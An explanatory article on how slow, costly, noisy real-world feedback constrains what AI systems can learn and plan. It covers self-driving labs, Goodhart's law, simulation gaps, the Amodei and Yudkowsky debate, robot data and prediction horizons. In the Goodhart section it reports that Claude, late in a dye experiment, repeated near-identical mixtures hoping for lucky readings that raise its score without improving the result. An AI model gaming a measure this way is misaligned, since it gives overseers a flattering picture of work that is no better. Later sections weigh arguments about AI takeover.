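# Whether real-world feedback constrains what AI systems can plan and do

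## What is real-world feedback, and why would an AI system need it?

Real-world feedback is information about what an action did, obtained by measuring the world afterward. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce a plan in seconds, such as a recipe for a new material, a timing scheme for traffic lights or a choice of who sees an advertisement. Finding out whether the plan works usually takes longer, because someone has to carry it out and measure the result. Researchers disagree about how much this delay holds AI back, and the answer varies a good deal by field.

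When an AI system proposes a recipe for a new coating, someone must still make the coating and test it to learn how well it works. *Scaling laws in machine learning on non-ideal experimental data enable inverse design* (Shizume, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on radiative-cooling paint, which cools a surface by sending its heat out to the sky as infrared light. The researchers' machine made 11,520 coatings at random, varying seven liquid ingredients and two settings of the process that drips the paint onto a plate. The researchers trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) on up to 10,000 of the results, then used the networks to find recipes that would absorb infrared light strongly and visible light hardly at all. They had to mix, dry and measure the proposed coatings to learn how good they were. Networks with more training data generally gave coatings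 closer to the target, but no proposed coating beat the best one in the original random collection.

Predictions sometimes hold up. A university release by Levy (2025), *AI-Created Materials Could Make Your Energy Bill Cheaper*, describes a machine-learning method that produced more than 1,500 designs for heat-emitting materials. According to ScienceBlog's *AI creates materials that could cut your cooling costs*, the researchers built and tested four of them, and the measurements closely matched the predictions. These results are good evidence for the method, but weaker evidence about any particular unbuilt design.

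### The feedback loop

A feedback loop is a cycle of four steps: decide, act, measure the result, and use the measurement for the next decision. A household thermostat runs this cycle. It switches the heater on or off, measures the room's temperature, and compares it with the set temperature to decide whether to switch the heater again. Engineers call this a closed-loop system because each action depends on the measured result of the last. A boiler on a timer is an open-loop system because it heats for the same hour every morning, however warm the house is.

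The timer works adequately if whoever set it guessed the weather correctly. Its planning horizon, which is how far ahead a plan must predict events to succeed, is the whole night. The thermostat's horizon is a few minutes because it can correct an error at the next reading. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a control-engineering textbook, lists this robustness to uncertainty among the main benefits of feedback. The drawbacks it lists include instability from badly designed feedback and sensor errors that affect the system's behaviour. For example, a thermostat mounted above a radiator measures air that is warmer than the rest of the house, so it keeps the house too cold.

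*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the same four steps. Claude Opus 5, a large language model from Anthropic, had to find a mixture of water and red, yellow and blue food colouring that absorbed light in a specified way. In each round, the model chose four volumes based on all the earlier results, which took 19 seconds on average. A robot then made the mixture and an instrument measured it, which took about four and a half minutes. The measurement went back to the model, and the next round began. A run of 48 rounds lasted about four hours and needed no human help.

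A model that chose instantly would therefore have saved only about fifteen minutes per run. Choosing better mixtures could save much more. Claude matched its three targets, to within the instrument's error, after 10, 23 and 11 rounds. The researchers compared Claude with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that picks each trial by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. That method took 21 and 34 rounds on two of the targets and missed the third. Each method was run only once per target, so the size of Claude's advantage is uncertain.

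Qin and colleagues' set-up is a small self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes larger ones as adding data processing and a database to the robots and the optimiser. *A self-driving lab for solution-processed electrochromic thin films* (2025) applies the cycle to coatings, preparing a batch of films, measuring them, updating its models and selecting the next batch. Shizume and colleagues used robots, but all 11,520 of their recipes were random, and they leave closed-loop learning to future work.

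### Five properties of feedback

How strongly feedback limits a system depends on five properties: how long the feedback takes to arrive, how much each trial costs, how noisy the results are, how well the measure matches the goal, and whether a failed trial can be undone. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes difficulties that correspond in some way to all five, for AI systems that learn on live equipment, patients or users.

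Feedback delay is the time between an action and a usable measurement of its result. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that the effects of a medical treatment may appear anywhere from hours to months later. Delay is separate from the number of results per day. Shizume and colleagues' coating machine produces nearly 1,000 measurements a day because it handles 384 coatings on one plate. But a full plate takes about 580 minutes, including an hour of drying, so a decision that depends on the whole plate can't be made for nearly ten hours. Running trials side by side produces more results but doesn't make any of them arrive sooner. It also requires more than one copy of the system, and a city, for example, has only one road network.

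The expense of each trial limits how many guesses anyone can test. Food colouring is cheap, and Claude's three runs cost $20.83, although the robot and its instruments required a substantial investment. A trial can also take up time on a machine needed for other work, or damage customers' goodwill.

Noise is variation in results that the action under test didn't cause. Two paints with the same nominal recipe can dry into visibly different films because solvent evaporates, particles clump or one patch of the plate is dirtier than another. A single good result may therefore be luck. Averaging repeated trials reduces random error, but slowly. Halving the error takes four times as many independent trials, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. This is why an A/B test, which assigns people at random to two versions of something and compares the outcomes, often needs a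 great many people to detect a small difference.

Feedback may also rely on a proxy measure, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters, such as clicks in place of profit. In the dye experiment, the proxy was light absorption at only three wavelengths. For one target, Claude and the Bayesian method produced mixtures with similar scores but visibly different colours.

Proxy measures become less trustworthy when a system pursues them hard. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where pushing the measure further doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. If very large discrepancies are rare but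 not negligible, a search for the highest score tends to find cases where the measure is badly wrong. Claude's behaviour late in the dye runs resembles the weak form. After concluding that the remaining error was noise, it kept repeating near-identical mixtures in the hope of a lucky reading, which would improve the score without improving the mixture. In one run, it used simulations to plan for such luck.

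Finally, some failures are permanent. Unlike a bad coating, a harmful dose of a drug can't be thrown away once a patient has taken it. This risk also limits what a system can learn. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that exploratory actions on a real system nearly always have consequences, so a learner has to be cautious, and its data cover only a small part of what it might have tried.

The table gives a rough placing of five fields, and each has plenty of exceptions.

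| Field | Delay | Cost per trial | Noise | Match between measure and goal | Can a failed trial be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to minutes | Very low | Low | Good where tests cover the whole task | Usually, before release |
| Advertising | Seconds for clicks, weeks or more for profit | Low to moderate | High | Poor for clicks, better for extra sales | Mostly, though the money is gone |
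| Traffic | Minutes to weeks | Moderate | High | Good for waiting times, weaker for safety | Signal settings can, crashes cannot |
| Materials | Minutes to months | Moderate to high | Moderate | Good for a laboratory property, weaker for years of use | Usually, by discarding the sample |
| Medicine | Hours to years | Very high | High | Often weak for early signs, strong for survival | Often not |

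Feedback that arrives sooner tends to match the goal less closely. An advertiser can count clicks today but has to wait until next quarter to measure profit, and a doctor can get a blood test result this week but has to wait years for a survival rate. A claim that someone has shortened a feedback loop should therefore be checked, because they may only have switched to a worse measure.

### Learning, checking and correcting

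People who say AI "needs feedback" may mean it needs feedback to learn a skill, to check a particular plan, or to correct a plan while carrying it out. An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others.

The broadest claim is about learning. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on whether automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that surpasses people in every domain, argues that getting good at most things requires practice. It adds that AI companies lack the data for that practice, and that learning more efficiently from each example would not help where the relevant data do not exist. If this is right, the delay is repeated many times, because practice consists of many trials and the later ones build on the earlier ones. But the practice does not always have to come from the task at hand. In the dye experiment, the instructions to Claude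 called the quantities x and y and never mentioned colour, yet the model did well by using general curve-fitting skills it already had.

It still needed at least ten measurements to match any of the targets. Even a skilled planner may need to check its plan, because what it has learned may not include some facts about the case, such as the strength of this particular batch of dye. Checking usually takes far fewer trials than learning does. One test may be enough, or several if the results are noisy, so a long delay may be tolerable if the plan is valuable enough.

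To correct a plan while carrying it out, a system needs measurements that arrive before an error becomes serious. One reading a day is enough for watering a garden but not for running a thermostat. Even a prompt measurement isn't enough if the system hasn't learned how to respond to it. *Physical AI (2026)* describes how a robot's early mistake can carry it into a situation that its training never covered, where its next action is worse and the errors compound, even though the robot can sense where it is. The remedy is training data that include the situations the robot actually reaches.

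In Shizume and colleagues' coating work, feedback from thousands of random samples was used for learning, and the proposed recipes were checked by making them. Feedback was not used for correcting, because nothing adjusted a coating while it dried.

### Simulation and reinforcement learning

One way to avoid slow and costly trials is to run them in a simulation, a computational approximation of some part of the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, without the risk of a falling robot injuring someone.

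Many of these robots learn by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions according to their results. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to make the expected total reward as large as possible. In the usual formulation the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The method needs many trials, which makes cheap simulated ones attractive.

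No simulator is perfect. The simulation gap is the loss of performance when a method developed in a simulator is used on the real system. Aljalbout and colleagues measure it as the difference between a policy's expected total reward in the simulator and in the real world. Some of the gap comes from omissions. For example, few simulators model a robot's battery, so when the voltage drops, a real robot may have less force available than it had in simulation. Training can also widen the gap, because a policy may earn high rewards by exploiting errors in the simulator. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with the simulator as the proxy. A policy can still transfer well without an exact copy of the world if it tolerates the differences.

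Someone also has to build the simulator. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning (2019)* observes that many real systems have no simulator and that making one can be extremely difficult. Builders need measurements of the real system, so simulation moves some of the need for feedback to an earlier stage.

### The dispute

Some people see the slowness of the real world as a lasting limit on AI. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists the speed of the outside world among the constraints on even very powerful AI, and people who stress this point expect experiments to set the pace however fast the reasoning becomes. Others expect intelligence and money to loosen the limit. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that an AI could build devices that run experiments much faster, or combine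 many laboratory requests into one. Companies that profit from quicker results also have a reason to pay for them. Both sides can accept that AI needs some feedback, but they disagree about how much of the present waiting is inherent in the process being tested, like the hour a coating takes to dry, and how much comes from how people now choose and run tests.

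## Can reasoning and simulation replace experiments?

Nobody needs to run an experiment if they can work out its result. Better reasoning could therefore reduce the waiting by getting more out of existing measurements, and an accurate simulator could reduce it further. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects a large speed-up with firm limits. Yudkowsky and Soares think those limits will be easier to overcome. The essayist Tom Reed and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will learn much of what it needs only by being used in the real world.

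### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast thinkers have to wait for slow tests. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour spent in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes but doesn't shorten the hour in the shop, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times faster.

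Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the general case. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s gets, the overall speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − p). The table applies this to an invented project with 40 days of thinking and 60 days of experiments.

| Change | Days of thinking | Days of experiments | Total | Gain |
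|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.4 | 60 | 60.4 | 1.7 times |
| Six times fewer experiments | 40 | 10 | 50 | 2 times |
| Both | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 | 9.6 times |
| Both, with ten times as much thinking | 4 | 10 | 14 | 7.1 times |

Thinking faster or needing fewer experiments saves little time alone, but the two together save a lot, because one shortens the thinking and the other shortens the laboratory work. The last row includes the extra thinking that avoiding experiments might require. At a hundred times human speed, reasoning that would take a person 100 days takes one day, so it is worth doing whenever it saves more than a day in the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in response to their own analogy, saying that the ability to think trades off against the need for results.

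Economists have a formula for such trade-offs. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on whether AI could rapidly improve AI, uses it to relate research output Y to the amount of thinking L and a second input K:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In that essay K is computing power, but it could equally stand for experiments. The number α sets how much weight thinking has, and ρ sets how easily thinking replaces the other input. When ρ is negative, more thinking can't raise output above a ceiling. Amdahl's law is the case where ρ is −1. In that case, with α at one half and K fixed at 1, a hundred times more thinking roughly doubles output, and the ceiling is 2. At the essay's example value of −0.2, the same increase multiplies output by six, and the ceiling is 32. People who agree that experiments are a bottleneck can therefore still expect very different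 gains from more thinking.

The time experiments take depends on how many must run in sequence, as well as on how many there are. Suppose the 60 days consist of twelve five-day tests. If each test depends on the result of the one before, the laboratory can finish sooner only by dropping tests. With enough equipment, it could run all twelve in five days if none depended on another, or in ten days if they had to run in two rounds of six. Ten days is the figure in the table, and the laboratory would reach it without skipping any tests. Most of the dispute is therefore about how many experiments reasoning can avoid and how many of the rest must run in sequence.

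### How far can intelligence get round the limits?

Amodei, writing in October 2024, borrows an idea from economics to ask what more intelligence adds when something else is scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five limits. One is the speed of the outside world. Another is the need for data, since intelligence can't make up for measurements nobody has taken. A third is intrinsic complexity, because some systems are too chaotic for even a very capable AI to predict much further ahead than people can. The other two are constraints from humans, such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

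Amodei expects AI to get round many of these limits in time. It might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. In biology, he guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He doubts that it could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers need some minimum number of rounds of experiments to learn things they can't deduce.

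If AI thought a hundred times faster but avoided no experiments, a project would achieve even the tenfold speedup only if thinking had previously taken up 91 per cent of its time. That is hard to believe of a science in which, as Amodei himself says, animal experiments can take months. But his forecast is about the rate of discovery in a whole field, and a field can raise its rate by running more projects at once without shortening any of them. He thinks that many of the most important discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another.

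His evidence is that people could have made some of these discoveries much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. This example only partly supports his claim, because researchers spent some of those years on experiments that the later work relied on, including the 2007 demonstration that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would still have had to do those experiments, though perhaps sooner and with fewer wrong turns.

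Some readers who commented on Amodei's essay at LessWrong, a discussion site, thought he had conceded too much. One asked how anybody could be confident that there is no way round these bottlenecks, given far more intellectual effort than civilisation has ever spent on a topic. Another argued that humanlike robots alone would make experiments at least ten times faster than working through human hands. Robots would save handling time, but they wouldn't make cells divide any sooner. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* stresses this biological delay in its reply to Amodei.

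Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful that an AI could manage with fewer experiments. They suggest that it might notice that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might also change many things in one complicated test and work out their separate effects afterwards. Statisticians already do this on a small scale. They can estimate the separate effects of seven ingredients from eight runs, as long as each ingredient's effect doesn't depend much on the others.

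They also suggest running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. But averaging the results, however many there are, can't remove an error that all the tests share, such as one caused by testing on mice instead of people.

They add that an engineer can sometimes skip the test by building something that works whichever guess is right. For example, they say the first GPS satellites had one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This works if there are few guesses and one design can accommodate them all. But ten separate yes-or-no uncertainties make 1,024 combinations, and a patient can't take every candidate drug at once.

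*If Anyone Builds It* also contrasts software with space probes. Software engineers experiment constantly because trying a change costs almost nothing. Probe engineers can't do that, so they spend much longer getting the design right and pack each probe with general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth. People evidently run fewer tests when each test costs more. But probe engineers also shake, heat and freeze their hardware on the ground before launch, so they replace expensive tests in space partly with reasoning and partly with cheaper tests on Earth.

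### Skills that need practice

Reed (2026) argues that an AI confined to a data centre would lack records of how most work is done, which is a more basic problem than lacking laboratory time. His essay, *The Goodhart Singularity* (cited earlier by its subtitle, *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*), asks how good AI would be at programming today if the internet had never existed. Programmers left billions of lines of working code online, so a model that learns to predict that code is learning the job itself. In most other work, people left descriptions and advice but no record of the steps they took. Reed compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

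Reed doesn't think simulated practice would fill the gap, for two reasons. The first is that an AI that can't see real outcomes has trouble telling whether it has improved. He says human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects. The second reason, which he admits is more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want by what they buy and refuse, so some of the facts a business needs don't exist until it offers something for sale, and no simulator could contain them in advance.

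A sufficiently quick learner could pick up these facts after deployment, but Reed argues that researchers couldn't develop one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a company could compare learning methods without any new deployment. It could take a field it already has good data on, such as chess, withhold that data from training, and measure how quickly the system learns the field. Repeating this over many fields would show whether one learning method beats another.

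This objection doesn't refute his point about markets, but how much data is needed remains an open question. A quick learner would still have to find out what customers want, though perhaps from far fewer of them. Claude needed few trials in Qin and colleagues' dye experiment because of its general skills. But negotiating a contract is much harder than mixing dyes, and a negotiator usually can't start again after a bad round. Reed says his claim about the data companies lack is partly a guess.

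Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion, and expect each stage to have its own speed limit. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives a legal example in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of these speed limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

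The later stages also feed back into the earlier ones. Narayanan states in slides from a talk that adoption limits the speed of innovation, because AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the original paper, illustrates this by comparing two AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of games against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about twenty years to develop, because engineers had to try each version on real roads. In the terms of the invented project, Waymo's rounds were long and each one depended on the last.

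Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades, partly for reasons unrelated to feedback. A law firm may put off buying a tool that everyone already knows to be good, because retraining staff is a nuisance or a regulator hasn't approved it. Their narrower argument about learning, which Second Thoughts quotes, is that new knowledge about medicines or economic policy will probably require experiments on people or organisations, and that societies won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. Second Thoughts offers two replies on behalf of people who expect faster change. AI might adapt itself to existing jobs in a way that earlier technologies couldn't, and bold early adopters might outcompete cautious firms. Either would shorten the rounds of real-world feedback, but companies would still have to go through them.

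### What data already existed?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. In May 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light as the theory predicts. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that careful thinkers didn't need the photographs. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Isaac Newton's theory can explain, and Einstein's theory gives the right figure.

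Probability theory supports them on this point. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after seeing some data equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the data under one theory and divided by its probability under the other. The date of the measurement doesn't appear in the rule, so an old measurement counts as much as a new one, provided that nobody adjusted the theory to fit it.

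They put the wait for new data at eight years, which is right only if the count starts in 1911, when Einstein published an early estimate of how far the Sun bends starlight. That estimate was half the value that his finished theory of 1915 gives. He corrected it before anyone had managed to measure the bending, which is better evidence for the power of reasoning than the eight-year wait.

But the same observations of Mercury had earlier led the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier to a wrong conclusion. He had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. In 1859 he explained Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing unseen matter closer to the Sun, but observers searched for decades and never found it. His reasoning was equally good both times, and only telescope observations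 showed which answer was right.

Einstein didn't need new experiments because astronomers had been timing Mercury's passages across the Sun since the seventeenth century. His example shows that a great thinker can get more from existing data than others do, but it leaves open what such a thinker could do without that data.

The Human Genome Project, which read the sequence of human DNA, is their other example. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Nobody could have deduced the order of three billion chemical letters from the data available at the start, so the researchers had to measure it. Improved methods and equipment made measurement faster, and the researchers could read many stretches of DNA in parallel because reading one doesn't depend on the result of another. They mapped most of the genome in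 the last two years, but finishing in 13 years instead of 15 made the whole project only 1.15 times faster than planned.

Amodei gives particle physics as an example of the opposite situation. He says that physicists have invented many theories but have too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. This is because, by Bayes' rule, if two theories give the same probability to everything that anyone has measured, the data don't change the odds between them. Einstein had an unexplained discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that separated his theory from Newton's. Without such a discrepancy, a better thinker can reject theories that contradict themselves and prefer simpler ones, but can't find out which of the remaining theories is true.

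Calculating the properties of materials raises a different problem, because the theory is already known. The Schrödinger equation, known for a century, describes how the electrons in a solid behave, but solving it exactly is infeasible for almost any real material. In table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid with ten points in each of the three dimensions, describing the joint state of those electrons takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

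Physicists therefore use approximations, for example to calculate a material's band gap. This is the range of energies that its electrons can't have, and it determines the colour of an LED. A quick method, the local density approximation, treats the electrons as if they were evenly spread and often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A more careful method, GW, is much more accurate, but its running time grows faster with the number of electrons. If the quick method takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, then for 1,000 electrons the quick method takes about 17 hours and GW takes about two years. Even GW isn't exact. In a 2006 comparison by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, a thorough version of it missed the measured gap by about 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

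A more intelligent system might well find better approximations, and nobody knows how good they could get. It would still lack facts about the particular sample, because the calculation describes a perfect crystal and a real one contains impurities that somebody has to measure. But the approximations already reduce the number of experiments needed. Researchers can calculate a rough value for a thousand candidate materials, discard the worst 900 and make only some of the rest. The sceptics' example thus supports the optimists on how many experiments calculation can avoid, though somebody must still make and measure the final candidates.

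### Substitutes for real robot data

Robotics is a good place to test whether simulation can replace experience, because robot data is slow and expensive to collect and researchers have tried hard to avoid collecting it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems have sometimes learned to control robots entirely in simulation. Sergey Levine of the robotics company Physical Intelligence doesn't dispute that simulation helps, but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system can't learn anything more about the world from experience it makes up itself. The system can still use that experience to rehearse and to consider what would have happened if it had acted differently.

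Information theory has an exact version of this claim. Let W be the facts about the world, D the data collected about them, and S any synthetic data that a computer makes from D alone. Then I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Synthetic data can still be very useful, because D may imply a great deal that nobody has worked out yet. AlphaZero is the extreme case, because the rules of chess describe the game completely, so a program that starts with them can learn the rest by playing against itself.

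No robot has a complete description of a kitchen, and Levine says that simulators written by people also have gaps, because they rely on incomplete human knowledge of physics. *Scaling Robot Data Without Dynamics Simulation or Robot Hardware* (2025) reports that many common simulators violate basic mechanics, such as the conservation of energy or momentum, and that modelling complicated contact between objects often takes extensive tuning. Levine expects that the best simulators will eventually be AI models that have learned how the world behaves. Such a model would first need real-world experience to learn from.

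Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* says that a "virtual cell", a simulation of a living cell, would let biologists run experiments on a computer, but that they must first collect the data to build it.

Levine thinks real data also makes the substitutes useful. He contrasts a trainee pilot in a flight simulator with someone playing a flying game. The pilot knows the training is for flying real passengers and pays attention to whatever will carry over, while the player learns to win the game. A robot model trained on several kinds of data at once has no indication of which kind matters. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine adds that more powerful models are better at distinguishing substitute data from real data, which leaves less overlap for them to learn from. Researchers can hide the differences, but he argues that this weakens the model. He therefore wants substitute data to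 supplement robot data, not replace it.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch, Levine and colleagues tested one substitute, videos of people doing chores. They started with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. People wearing head-mounted cameras recorded three to five hours of video for each of four tasks. The researchers tracked the people's hands in three dimensions to train the model on this data as if it came from another kind of robot. Each task included something that appeared in the human videos but not in the robot data, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or sorting eggs by colour.

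Adding the videos helped in every case. Success at tidying a spice rack in the new kitchen rose from 32 to 71 per cent, and at tidying a dresser from 25 to 50 per cent. The score for clearing a table of unfamiliar objects rose from 53 to 63 per cent. The model trained only on robot data put eggs into the cartons more or less at random and got 57 per cent right, while the model also trained on the videos got 78 per cent.

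These results weaken the view that a robot must practise every new task itself. But the human videos helped only when the model had already trained on robot data from a wide enough range of tasks, places and machines. With less varied training, the videos helped little, and the model represented humans and robots quite separately. This is what one would expect from Levine's argument. The videos were also recordings of the real world, so they are not evidence for simulation, and someone had to visit the new kitchen to film there. The model still learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone, because the researchers couldn't reliably judge from video how far a human hand was open.

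Mixing real and synthetic data has become a common compromise. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model for humanoid robots trained on real robot recordings, human videos and synthetic data. The paper reports that the model beat the best existing imitation learning methods on standard tests, though those tests were simulated. It also reports that the model performed well at two-handed tasks on a physical humanoid.

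It is still an open question how much real data a robot needs. One reader of Levine's essay objected that a tennis player can become strong mostly through drills before facing serious opponents, so substitutes might account for most of the learning, if not all of it. The results from Kareer and colleagues are compatible with this. A few hours of video helped a lot once the model had broad robot experience, but collecting that experience had taken many robots and many homes. Levine expects much of the next stage of progress to come from robots already in use. In an interview with Automated, a robotics podcast, he said progress depends on collecting the right real-world data and building systems that improve through deployment, which is close to what Reed says about AI in general.

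## Does missing feedback limit long-range plans?

An AI system that learns from being used needs timely results, and some decisions produce none for years. A company that sells its product at a loss to win customers may wait that long to find out whether those customers will stay when the price goes up. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that greater intelligence would help AI much less with decisions like this than with engineering or programming. They were replying to the fear that AI systems could defeat humanity by planning further ahead than people can.

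### Short-term work and long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman count work as short-term if other people can judge the product on its own merits, as they can with a computer program or a scientific paper. A bridge has to stand for decades, but designing one counts as short-term work because engineers can test the design's strength before anyone builds the bridge. A strategy for a company or a country is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until someone has carried it out.

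A reader of the essay objected that scientists follow long strategies too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, and nobody knew whether it would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof about twenty years later. The objection is fair for professions, but Barak and Edelman's distinction still holds for individual decisions.

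Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can explain how a decision would improve something the executive understands, such as market share. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy so intricate that the board could only trust it, as with a chess program's decision to give up its queen for reasons spread over thousands of possible continuations. Barak and Edelman doubt that the AI-run firm would do much better, because they think the world is too unpredictable for such plans to succeed.

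They compare this to weather forecasting. Elaborate computer models easily beat rules of thumb a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks the further ahead they forecast, until no model does better than the average for the time of year. They expect forecasts about companies and countries to follow the same pattern, because so many people are reacting to one another. They call such systems chaotic, meaning mainly that small differences at the start grow into large ones later. Amodei's limit of intrinsic complexity is the same idea.

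### How far ahead can anyone predict?

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the present is wrong by a small amount δ, and the error grows exponentially at a rate λ, so that after t days it is δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal gives the prediction horizon T:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If λ is 1 per day and the tolerable error is 1,000 times the initial one, T is 6.9 days. Measuring the initial state 1,000 times more precisely only doubles T, to 13.8 days. A forecaster who gets that precision by averaging independent readings needs a million times as many. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, likewise notes that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements.

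The formula assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the system works. Someone with a poor model can forecast better by thinking harder, but only until the measurements limit the forecast more than the model does. Sotala points out that such limits exist without people being anywhere near them.

The horizon also depends heavily on λ. If errors double once a year, the same ratio of 1,000 gives a horizon of ten years, which is long enough for most business strategies. Barak and Edelman don't estimate λ for companies or countries, so their argument shows that returns to skill eventually run out, but not when.

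Barak and Edelman offer some evidence about people, from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. But boards also choose executives for experience, charm and connections, which lowers the average test score even if every extra point makes an executive better at the job. The scores are also weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

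Too little practice at making long-term decisions could also explain the executives' scores. Sotala describes a 1992 comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed weather forecasters and chess masters among the professions that perform well, and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those that perform badly. Part of the difference was feedback. Forecasters repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right, whereas a chief executive may make only a few large strategic decisions in a career. An AI trained on the histories of thousands of companies might do much better than any executive if the problem is lack of practice, but not if it is chaos.

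### Measuring again during the plan

The formula assumes that the forecaster measures only once. With daily measurements, the error grows only 2.7-fold before the next reading resets it, so an instrument nearly 370 times less accurate would be good enough. A thermostat likewise needs only short forecasts because it keeps measuring the temperature.

This works only if the planner measures something that matters and can still change course. The company selling at a loss can count its customers every day, but it can't tell from the count how many will leave when the price rises. If it has meanwhile built a factory to supply them, it can't easily undo that decision.

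Errors in the planner's model also accumulate. AI systems often plan with a learned model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and such a model can be wrong even if it starts from perfect measurements. Suppose that at each step the model's prediction departs from reality with probability at most ε. The plan has H steps, and each can earn between 0 and 1 points. After t steps, the probability that the predicted course of events has departed from the real one is at most tε, so the model can misjudge the average reward at the next step by at most tε. Adding this up over the whole plan gives

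total error ≤ ε(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2

Researchers in reinforcement learning call results of this kind simulation lemmas. The table uses an ε of 1 per cent. It compares a plan made once with one where the planner measures the real situation every ten steps and predicts again from there.

| Steps in the plan | Largest possible error, no feedback | Largest possible error, measuring every ten steps |
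|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 points | 0.45 points |
| 50 | 12.25 points | 2.25 points |
| 100 | 49.5 points | 4.5 points |

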